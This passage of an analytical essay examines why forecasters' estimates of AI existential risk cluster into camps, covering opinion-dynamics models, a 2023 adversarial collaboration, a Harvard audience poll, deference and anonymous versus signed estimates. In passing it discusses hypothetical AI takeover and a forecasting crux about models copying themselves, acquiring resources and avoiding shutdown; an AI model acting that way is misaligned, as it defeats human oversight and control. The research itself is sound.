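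About half of the simulations ended with stable factions, 40% with everybody right and 10% with everybody wrong. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings. They also counted a single permanent dissenter as a faction. When factions formed, one side was above 99% and the rest stayed at various figures below 50%. In another version, people treated reports from distant colleagues as evidence for the opposite conclusion, and the second side sank below 1%.

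Something similar could happen with AI risk. An optimist who thinks that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations has a reason to discount those companies' findings about dangerous behaviour in their own models. An important difference is that nobody can run ten trials of superintelligence and count the catastrophes. O'Connor and Weatherall also made B the better treatment, so the near-certain faction in their model is right by construction, which doesn't support people who are nearly certain about AI.

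*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes how scientists who want to act like their peers can also split into stable factions. The paper presents this as a way polarization could arise, not as evidence that it does arise that way.

### What each model would leave in a survey

| Model | One survey, after opinions settle | Repeated surveys of the same people |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot averaging in a connected group | One shared estimate | The overall range keeps shrinking |
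| Bounded confidence | Identical estimates within each cluster, with clusters further apart than the tolerance | People draw together inside each cluster, and no two people ever swap rank |
| Argument exchange among similar people | Consensus, or two camps at opposite ends | If camps form, their averages move outwards and the middle empties |
| Discounted evidence | Consensus, or one side near certainty and the rest scattered or near zero | The same evidence moves the two sides by different amounts |

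*On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) notes that under bounded confidence, once opinions have settled, any two people must either agree exactly or differ by more than the tolerance. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, two MIRI respondents gave 96% and 98% on the misalignment question. For the model to fit these as settled opinions, the tolerance would have to be less than two points, which would mean that almost nobody listened to anybody else. More plausibly, opinions had not settled, people's answers were noisy, or people don't follow this rule.

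One survey isn't enough to tell which model is right, because of noise and because opinions may still be changing. A survey might find five people near 13%, one at 50% and three near 88%. Under bounded confidence, the next year's survey would find the same thing. If the camps were giving each other's views a little weight, as in the slow version of DeGroot's model, it would find them closer together. If they were exchanging arguments mainly with their own side, it would probably find them further apart. The first survey would be identical in all three cases, and also if nobody had ever changed their mind and each camp had hired people who already agreed with it.

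Following the same people for several years would help but may not be enough. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that separating influence from the tendency of similar people to form ties generally requires strong assumptions. A better test would control who talks to whom, as Mäs and Flache did, and record which arguments each person already knew.

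The models may also be wrong about people. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) tests several of them on the European Social Survey, which has asked Europeans about their opinions over many years. The models did well on simulated data but failed to predict later years of the real survey. When the researchers tuned them to the real data, most ended up predicting that each year's opinions would be the same as the previous year's.

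## What has happened when people discussed AI risk together?

Two studies have measured the same people's views on AI risk before and after a discussion of it. In the first, worried and unworried forecasters argued with each other for eight weeks in 2023. In the second, the audience at Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 answered a poll before and after he spoke.

### Eight weeks with the other side

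The 2022 tournament failed to bring experts and superforecasters closer together, and critics blamed shallow discussion. The organisers tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second attempt as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

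Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, partly because the sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world's annual output below $1 trillion for a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and fed would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary broadly shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, so that reader would have looked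 much less worried than the group on this question.

The report lists every participant's first and last forecast, so readers can calculate the spread within each group. One sceptic's first forecast contained a typo, so the table uses the figure they intended.

| | Concerned, before | Concerned, after | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
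| Mean | 28.4% | 23.4% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 19.5 | 14.7 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation, log-odds | 1.12 | 1.04 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

The gap between the median forecasts of the concerned and sceptical groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but only from 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

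Much of this movement had little to do with the other group. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said it was because governments or the public were taking the danger more seriously. One of them made the biggest change in the study, from 60% to 30%. These people might have changed their forecasts just as much without meeting a sceptic, but we can't tell because nobody ran a comparison group that forecast twice without discussion.

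Another concerned participant lowered their probability of catastrophe from 65% to 55% after the discussions made it seem more plausible that people would survive an AI takeover. They now gave this outcome a 10% chance. They still expected AI to take control, but the project's definition of catastrophe did not include a takeover that people survive.

### Did either group become more united?

The concerned group's forecasts moved closer together in percentage points, but more than half of the fall in their standard deviation came from one person who went from 60% to 30%. In log-odds, the standard deviation hardly changed, and the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts grew slightly, from 3.8 to 3.9.

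The sceptics' spread fell more in log-odds, but only because one person went from one in 100 million to one in a million. Without that person, the standard deviation would have been 2.8 before and 2.9 after. This sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. The sceptic then multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

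Two other sceptics mentioned other people's estimates as a reason for changing their own. One doubled a forecast because most people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds. This person had cut the forecast earlier, though, and still finished below where they started. The other had learned that somebody's estimate was higher than expected. Both are small examples of social influence, but the published list doesn't show whether the people who influenced them were sceptics.

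The organisers recruited people for having very high or very low estimates, so the gap between the groups is not evidence that the wider field has camps. More surprisingly, the two groups' ranges nearly met. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, though estimates in the concerned group went as high as 55%.

### What a crux is, and why the best one did so little

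A crux is a smaller question whose answer would change someone's mind about a bigger one. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. For each of the most promising ones, participants then forecast whether the event would happen and said how likely they would consider a catastrophe by 2100 if it did.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice thinks the boom has a 1% chance and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. Once they know in 2030 whether the boom happened, they will nearly agree about the risk.

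None of the real cruxes came close to this. The best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off without human help. The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom this question had a typical effect, a sceptic called Blake in the report and a concerned participant called Yael.

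| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. The gap would be 30.3 points if the finding occurred and 19.2 if it did not, so the expected gap once the answer is known is about 21.7 points (0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2), one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the reduction is 5.35%.

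If testers did find these abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake barely would, so they would disagree more. They are expected to converge only because testers probably won't find these abilities, which would make Yael a little less worried. The typical sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that testers would find the abilities.

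A low estimate also limits how much someone can expect to change their mind. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later reach 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than their current one. A single question could therefore move most sceptics a long way only if its answer was one they had considered very unlikely.

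Participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would imply for AI risk. If the global economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, ten of the 22 said they would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said they would lower it, and four said they would not change it. Some thought such growth would show that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI. Both views appeared in both groups, so people with similar estimates could react to the same news in opposite ways.

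But these conditional forecasts are unstable. The organisers twice asked about a future in which AI had killed large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of existential catastrophe in that future was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, which was lower than their median for a future without the two events. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

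### They understood each other and still disagreed

In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group would have put them. This is decent evidence that the sceptics had heard the case for worry. It doesn't prove deep understanding, since a person can recite an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

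Participants disagreed partly about which outcome to treat as the default. Sceptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. If catastrophe requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five such events, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. Two people can therefore agree on how uncertain each step is and still give very different estimates of the risk.

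The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, while concerned participants thought past trends were a poor guide to something as new as superhuman AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise found that people disagree mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals.

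Like the 2023 participants, people in adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely convert. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars on whether such a project had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Closer over a thousand years

The two groups agreed far more when the organisers asked about other outcomes and later dates. The last two rows of the table cover any of six bad outcomes: three routes to extinction, the loss of half the population, and two ways AI could make typical human life miserable.

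| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 3.8 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 0.4 |

When the gap between the groups is measured in log-odds, most of the agreement comes from counting more outcomes, even with the same deadline. Sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everybody, but not nearly as hard to kill half of humanity or make life wretched. When the gap is measured in percentage points, counting more outcomes widens it, and only the longer deadline narrows it.

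The deadline matters because the groups expected trouble at different times. The concerned participants put almost all of their 40% before 2100. The sceptics put most of theirs later, with medians of 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. The sceptics argued that robots would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems.

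The groups' answers were closer because the question was different, not because anyone changed their mind. An estimate of a 30% or 40% chance of something bad in a thousand years may partly reflect uncertainty, but the answers do show that the sceptics were not dismissing AI's dangers. Similarly, in a May and June 2026 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters both thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

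### Whose change of mind would count?

Of all the cruxes with an answer by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say that their estimates had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would estimate at least a 5% chance of extinction. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

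Neither group gave the other's authorities as much weight as its own. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said the researchers' change of mind would make no difference to them. Both groups thought the researchers would probably stay worried. That would make concerned participants more worried and leave most sceptics' views unchanged, so the answer to this question was likely to widen the disagreement.

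Even the most informative questions were worth little compared with knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The question about peers was worth about 2.4% as much to the typical concerned participant and about 1.2% as much to the typical sceptic. The rankings are also uncertain because each group had only eleven people, although those of the two questions about peers were fairly stable when the researchers resampled their data.

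Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. One is normative influence, in which people defer to their social or intellectual peers. The other is informational influence. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen important new evidence that would probably convince you too. The researchers consider the second explanation more likely but leave distinguishing between the two to future work.

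The informational explanation is plausible, because participants were imagining a future with seven more years of evidence. But their indifference to the other side doesn't favour it over deference, since people might ignore outsiders either because they defer to their own circle or because they think outsiders reason badly. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by showing some people only their peers' new estimates and others only the evidence behind them. If the estimates alone moved people, even when the peers had seen nothing new, deference would be the better explanation.

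Either kind of influence could make a camp more united. Even informational influence can mislead people who forget that their peers influence each other. Suppose one alignment researcher finds reassuring evidence and lowers their estimate, and two colleagues lower theirs because they trust that researcher. An outsider who sees all three changes may count three pieces of evidence when there is only one.

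People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them became less worried because governments began to pay attention to AI during the project. Their colleagues' opinions could also matter more or less than they predicted.

### An evening at Harvard

The second study had a much simpler design. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

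People answered the same anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. About 180 attended, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 who answered both times. The mean estimate among those 89 of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine of them chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one, and 54 didn't change.

The audience's mean rose by about 0.26 in log-odds in roughly an hour, while the concerned group's mean in the adversarial collaboration fell by the same amount over eight weeks.

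The biggest shifts came from the people who knew least about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, also moved up. Only two experts (20%) moved down, which is hardly evidence that expertise makes people resist the argument. The decline from the first row to the third is more convincing evidence.

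Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimates went from 17% to 28%. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they really changed their beliefs. But people can grow more confident without good reason, as the students in the Zurich experiment did.

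### Was it group polarization?

At first sight, the result fits group polarization, because an audience that was already far more worried than most AI researchers became even more worried. The persuasive-arguments account of group polarization would also predict that newcomers move most, because they have heard the fewest arguments.

However, an ordinary persuasive talk would produce the same pattern. The audience spent most of the event listening to an advocate rather than talking to each other. Soares leads MIRI and co-wrote both the study and the book the event was about. Undecided people might have moved just as far after hearing the same talk.

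The Harvard study had only one group, so its before-and-after difference combines the effects of the arguments, the speaker and the crowd with any drift in answers that would have happened anyway. Comparison groups could have helped separate these. People in one group could have watched a recording alone, to remove the effect of the crowd, while those in another discussed AI risk without a speaker. A third group could have answered the survey before and after an unrelated lecture, to measure the drift. The difference may also include politeness, since people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel they ought to report more concern, even anonymously.

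We don't know how long the change lasted, because the second survey came straight after the event. Also, 40 people who answered the first survey have no matching answer to the second. If they were less impressed by the talk, the true shift in the audience was smaller than the surveys showed.

The study also gives no clear sign of convergence. Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to their familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, people who were less familiar with it tended to give higher estimates. Kestin and Soares report how many people changed their answers and in which direction, but not whether the audience's answers became more or less spread out overall.

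### The study nobody seems to have done

In the adversarial collaboration, people from opposing camps talked to each other, while the participants at Harvard mostly listened to one man. Neither study collected private estimates from members of a single camp before and after they discussed AI risk among themselves. No published study seems to have done this with MIRI's researchers, a company's safety staff or a group of firm sceptics.

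The 2022 tournament came closest to having each camp discuss AI risk on its own, because superforecasters and experts at first debated separately. But both groups were already divided about AI, so participants could hear many opposing arguments from their own teammates.

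## Do members of a camp agree because they influence one another?

The evidence on why members of a camp agree is indirect, because nobody has followed them from before they joined until after they left. It consists of a few people's estimates at different points in their careers, some first-hand accounts and a survey about deference. The table lists five explanations and what to expect if each were the main one.

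| Why members agree | Before joining | After joining | After leaving | Anonymous and signed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People join, or employers choose them, because they already agree | Close together | Little change | Little change | The same |
| They share evidence and arguments | Spread out | Closer, and members can give the new reasons | Little change until new evidence appears | The same |
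| They defer to respected colleagues | Spread out | Closer, without new reasons | Drift towards whomever they trust next | The same |
| They shade what they say to fit in | Spread out | Stated views move closer, private views don't | Stated views spread out again | Anonymous answers more spread out |
| They use the same definition of catastrophe | Spread out, if their definitions differ | Closer | Little change if they keep the definition | The same |

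Several of these can apply to one person. Someone might join MIRI with an estimate of 60%, hear arguments that raise it to 75%, go up to 85% because Nate Soares is so sure, and tell a reporter 90%.

### Estimates before and after a move

Soares was already very pessimistic before he ran MIRI. In 2014 the Financial Times paraphrased him as giving only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, which is close to his 2025 figure of at least 95% for extinction on current trends. According to his colleague Rob Bensinger, he was more hopeful for a while in between, and put humanity's chance of success at 10% or higher after some key people at a conference in Puerto Rico impressed him. He became gloomier again when the political situation worsened and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. So his estimate changed largely in response to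 people outside MIRI.

That looks like selection, but influence can also come before the job. A person can read Eliezer Yudkowsky for years, become convinced and then apply to MIRI, and a survey of new staff would count them as already agreeing. Workshops may have a similar effect. A co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught clear thinking, later alleged that its workshops had a half-hidden aim of making participants afraid of AI and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. Bensinger attended two of the workshops and found neither dishonest.

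People who change employers provide a cleaner test of whether colleagues influence one another's estimates. When Evan Hubinger left MIRI after three years, he wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that the move did not mean any substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety. *If Anyone Builds It* records that Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of doom at 70% in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. In April 2025, a year after he left, he put it at 70% to 80%. If his colleagues had been holding his estimate down, it should have risen more. But both men have unusually firm opinions, and Hubinger was describing his beliefs only at the time he left.

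Other people have changed their minds a great deal without an obvious push from an employer. Dan Hendrycks's estimate, for example, went from about 20% to above 80%. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* describes a move away from MIRI's outlook, which the writer had accepted as a new PhD student in 2018. At that time the writer's picture of future AI came largely from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that explicitly search through possible moves. The writer now expects AI to improve less abruptly but to arrive sooner. A slower takeoff should lower the risk and an earlier one should raise it, so the writer's p(doom) could have risen or fallen.

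*Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is the most detailed account of life inside a camp. In this online dialogue, Kwa and several teammates look back on a project that Soares mentored. For about one week in six, they talked to him for around four hours a day. Kwa had joined partly as a bet that Soares had noticed dangers other researchers were neglecting, a bet he could make without already agreeing with Soares. His teammate Peter Barnett said the group began with a more mainstream outlook and then set out to learn Soares's. After a year of close contact, Barnett could often tell how Soares would fault a proposal, but he was stepping back to work out what he himself believed.

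### Reasons that outsiders don't hear

Colleagues often know things that other people don't, and not only about unreleased models. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, describes how safety researchers have built their own channels for sharing work outside ordinary peer review. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the magazine that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time for writing. If so, the people with the most alarming views may publish the least of their reasoning.

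One could test how much private evidence matters by seeing how estimates change when it becomes public. If company staff are worried mainly because of what they have seen in unreleased models, outsiders' estimates should rise toward theirs after each release. If the gap stays the same, something else is causing it.

At MIRI, secrecy also limited what colleagues told each other. Kwa's team could not share Soares's ideas outside the project without his approval, and Soares kept most of his detailed models even from the team because he feared they could help people build more capable AI. Anyone who came to share his conclusions therefore had to take part of the case on trust. The secrecy delayed criticism too. When the team talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had known about them.

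One side of a debate can have better-developed arguments even when nobody keeps secrets. A forecaster who puts the probability of doom at about 10% argued that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for AI risk, while nobody has put the same effort into the case against. One of his colleagues compared this to Christian apologetics. People who find the case for AI risk absurd mostly do something else, so their best objections never get written. Bensinger replied that this matters less now that the field is older, since the thousandth argument is much less likely than the tenth to change the picture.

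The two also disagreed about why people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to become more worried about AI. The forecaster suspected social pressure. Bensinger thought there was stronger pressure everywhere else not to worry, and said that having peers to discuss the subject with had helped him seriously consider a strange-sounding idea. Newcomers' estimates would rise under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, one could ask newcomers which arguments had changed their minds, and ask them again after they moved away.

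### Deferring to people who have thought about it more

Ben Garfinkel observes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that most people defer somewhat to people they respect when they form a view of AI risk. He calls this reasonable, especially for people who don't yet know much about AI. Such deference may still be too common. Safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) listed "not enough independent thought" among the field's mistakes, though none of the interviewees was from MIRI.

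The best data on deference are about timelines (when advanced AI will arrive), not p(doom). In *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), 91 forum users named the three people they deferred to most. The two most common answers were the users themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common were Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

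The survey probably understates deference. Respondents volunteered, and Clarke suspected that people with their own view were more eager to take part because having one is "cool". A commenter suggested that the survey showed only whom people say they defer to. Someone who names a less famous person may also be deferring to Cotra indirectly, if that person got their view from her.

A few people have described deferring to others about p(doom) itself. Hinton lowered his estimate from above 50% to between 10% and 20% to account for other people's opinions, a shift of at least 1.4 in log-odds. An employee of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, found the arguments of worried experts persuasive, but lowered the resulting estimate to about 5% because of doubts about the community around those experts. The employee acknowledged that this method rewards experts for exaggerating. If listeners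 halve every estimate, an expert who wants them to believe 20% has to say 40%. Another forum user had seen no sign of such exaggeration, but suspected that many people say 5% just to mean that they can't rule doom out.

Deference can pull people in different camps closer together, as it did with Hinton, or make a single camp more uniform, depending on whose opinions people defer to. One forum user predicted that if surveys asked people for both a personal estimate and one that took other people's views into account, the second set would be closer together. A contributor to *Broad timelines*, a discussion of when advanced AI will arrive, usually gives figures closer to the personal estimate to avoid "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who were themselves deferring. The contributor admits that the two kinds of estimate are hard to separate, because even a personal view comes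 from talking to many people. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests the simpler remedy of saying outright, "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines".

### What people feel able to say

Bensinger's 2021 survey prompted a debate about whether reputation pushes people's stated estimates up or down. One participant in the debate had felt uneasy answering the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers, because they were giving 65% to things they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their true estimates anyway because they thought the survey was anonymous. But in two conversations with people whom a high figure might have put off, they had noticed themselves giving unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive early.

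Bensinger expected public estimates to be too low in general. Someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. Pessimists may also worry about causing a panic or being accused of it. They have little to gain from correctly predicting extinction, since nobody would survive to give them credit.

If he is right, anonymous estimates should be higher than signed ones. Another participant kept a database of about fifteen earlier estimates, most of them signed, and Bensinger's survey would have ranked roughly fourth from the top. That fits, but three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower figures than Bensinger's. The uneasy respondent gave little weight to two of them, because one dated from 2008 and the other covered machine learning researchers in general. The third was the 2020 survey, which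 went to much the same field as Bensinger's.

As Bensinger warned, the pressure may instead have raised the answers to his survey. The published spreadsheet is anonymous, but he removed the names himself, and the five respondents from MIRI were answering a colleague. Three of them still gave 70% or less, well below the figures their leaders give in public, so the pressure to conform can't have been overwhelming.

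Kwa's account suggests that people on the project held back disagreements with Soares. He said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and added, "I think this conditioned us to express less disagreement with him." Kwa had many disagreements that he was too afraid to raise, though he thought he could be talked out of a good number of them. Barnett also found the conversations uncomfortable. Their teammate Jeremy Gillen remembered the project much more fondly and thought Soares had done a good job given his goals. The disagreements were mostly about research, but people may be similarly reluctant to voice disagreement about p(doom).

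People probably shade their estimates towards what their audience considers normal. In 2023 Kokotajlo called it "very unreasonable" to put the probability of doom below about 20%. Someone who privately believes 15% might say 20% among people who agree with Kokotajlo and 5% at a machine learning conference. Signed estimates would then look more uniform within each camp than private ones. Asking the same people twice, once anonymously and once for publication, would test this, but nobody seems to have done it.

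Putting one's name to an estimate has probably become riskier. Axios reported that many people treated Hubinger's September 2026 estimate as a public relations blunder or "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. A colleague with a similar view could reasonably decide it was safer to say AI "could" be catastrophic and leave out the number.

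### A shared picture of catastrophe

Members of a camp may also agree because they mean the same thing by doom. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. If colleagues share that convention, ten of them could say 10% and agree only that the outcome is very uncertain.

People at MIRI may share a view of how the catastrophe would go. Christiano gives takeover and extinction different probabilities, but Soares and Yudkowsky have little reason to, because they expect a superintelligence that escapes control to kill everyone. A newcomer who adopted MIRI's view could report a much higher chance of extinction without changing their mind about how likely AI is to escape control. Asking about takeover and extinction separately would reveal this.

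### The same tests for optimists

Yann LeCun, one of the optimists, has held much the same view at Meta and at his own company, so Meta's influence can't be the whole explanation. He has been building AI in both jobs, however, and that work could have influenced his view. Selection is also plausible, since a researcher who thinks AI is nearly harmless has no reason to avoid building it.

Sceptics can also defer, sometimes by discounting whatever the other camp believes. A LessWrong commenter reported that his brother had decided not to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist and found his circle "culty". The brother may be right about the risk, but he based his view on his opinion of Yudkowsky and his circle. His view shouldn't be counted as a separate assessment of AI, and neither should that of someone who worries because Yudkowsky does.

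Sceptics may feel pressure to fit in as well. Bensinger suspects that many machine learning researchers look calm because everybody around them looks calm. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that in a 2022 survey of 738 people who had published at or attended leading machine learning conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Bensinger saw far less concern in researchers' public statements. A forum user replied that he was reading too much into the survey. The user argued that many researchers distrust abstract arguments without experiments behind them, so they will write down a number if asked but don't really hold any probability of extinction. On that account, they share a standard of evidence and aren't hiding their fears.

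### When agreement is reasonable

Even if members of a camp do influence each other, their agreement may be perfectly rational. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability if three conditions hold:

1. They started from the same prior probabilities.
2. They both update by Bayes' rule.
3. Their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

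Suppose Ann and Ben both start out thinking there is a 50% chance of catastrophe. Ann sees evidence that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, which takes her to 80%. Ben sees separate evidence that is three times as likely, which takes him to 75%. If they share their estimates and each knows how the other reasons, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. Their combined odds are 12 to 1, so they agree on 92%, which is higher than either's estimate alone. In an experiment this would look like group polarization, even though neither made a mistake.

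Agreeing on a number doesn't guarantee that people have used all their evidence, though. Suppose Ann and Ben each secretly toss a fair coin and are asked whether the coins match. Each says 50%, so they agree immediately, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen. Colleagues who exchange p(doom) figures without their reasons can miss a great deal of each other's evidence in the same way.

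Aumann's conditions are also hard to meet. People who argue about AI risk start from different assumptions, for example about whether survival or disaster is the default. Their estimates aren't common knowledge either, if senior staff really do say one thing to the press and another in private.

The theorem also applies to rivals. Soares and LeCun know each other's positions well enough that, if its conditions held for them, they would have to agree too. People who converge with their colleagues but not with their critics must have different priors from those critics or think the critics reason badly. Either may be justified, but only on grounds other than the critics' conclusions about AI risk.

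### How many opinions is a camp worth?

Ann and Ben could multiply their odds only because they had seen different evidence. If they had both read the same report and reached 80%, they should both stay at 80%. Treating each other's estimate as new evidence would count the report twice and take them to 94%. Deference also leads to double counting. If nineteen people copy a respected colleague's estimate, a survey of all twenty contains only one independent judgement.

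Partial overlap has a standard formula. Suppose each of *n* people gives the right answer plus some error, the errors are typically the same size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The "right answer" here is the probability that the best possible use of today's evidence would give. If the variance of one person's error is s², the variance of the error in the group's average is

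s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With *m* fully independent people it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as reliable as the group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For twenty people with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation of errors | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
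| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A group's effective number can't exceed 1/r, however large the group gets. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people provide no more information than two independent people would.

Members of a camp can agree closely because they are all right, so close agreement does not show that *r*, the correlation between their errors, is high. The expected variance of estimates within a group is s² × (1 − r), where s² is the variance of each person's error. Two groups of twenty could therefore both have an average estimate of 20% and a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, even if s² is 1 and the errors are independent in one group, while s² is 2 and the correlation is 0.5 in the other. No one could tell the groups apart from a survey of their estimates. But one standard error around the average runs from about 17% to 24% in the independent group,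 and from about 8% to 41% in the correlated one.

Estimating *r* requires many questions with known answers, to check whether the same people tend to make the same errors. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, which suggests that even people from different professions can share an error. Nobody can check whether their errors about extinction correlate as strongly.

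Knowing where people get their views is a partial substitute. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views on timelines depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so a person who consults all three may be getting much less than three independent opinions. The same goes for twenty sceptics who are all reassured by how controllable today's AI systems are, because they will all be wrong if that controllability is a poor guide to superintelligence.

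In a camp of twenty with a correlation of 0.5, adding more like-minded colleagues would raise the effective number by less than 0.1, however many joined. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it by 1, if the group gave that person's estimate enough weight.
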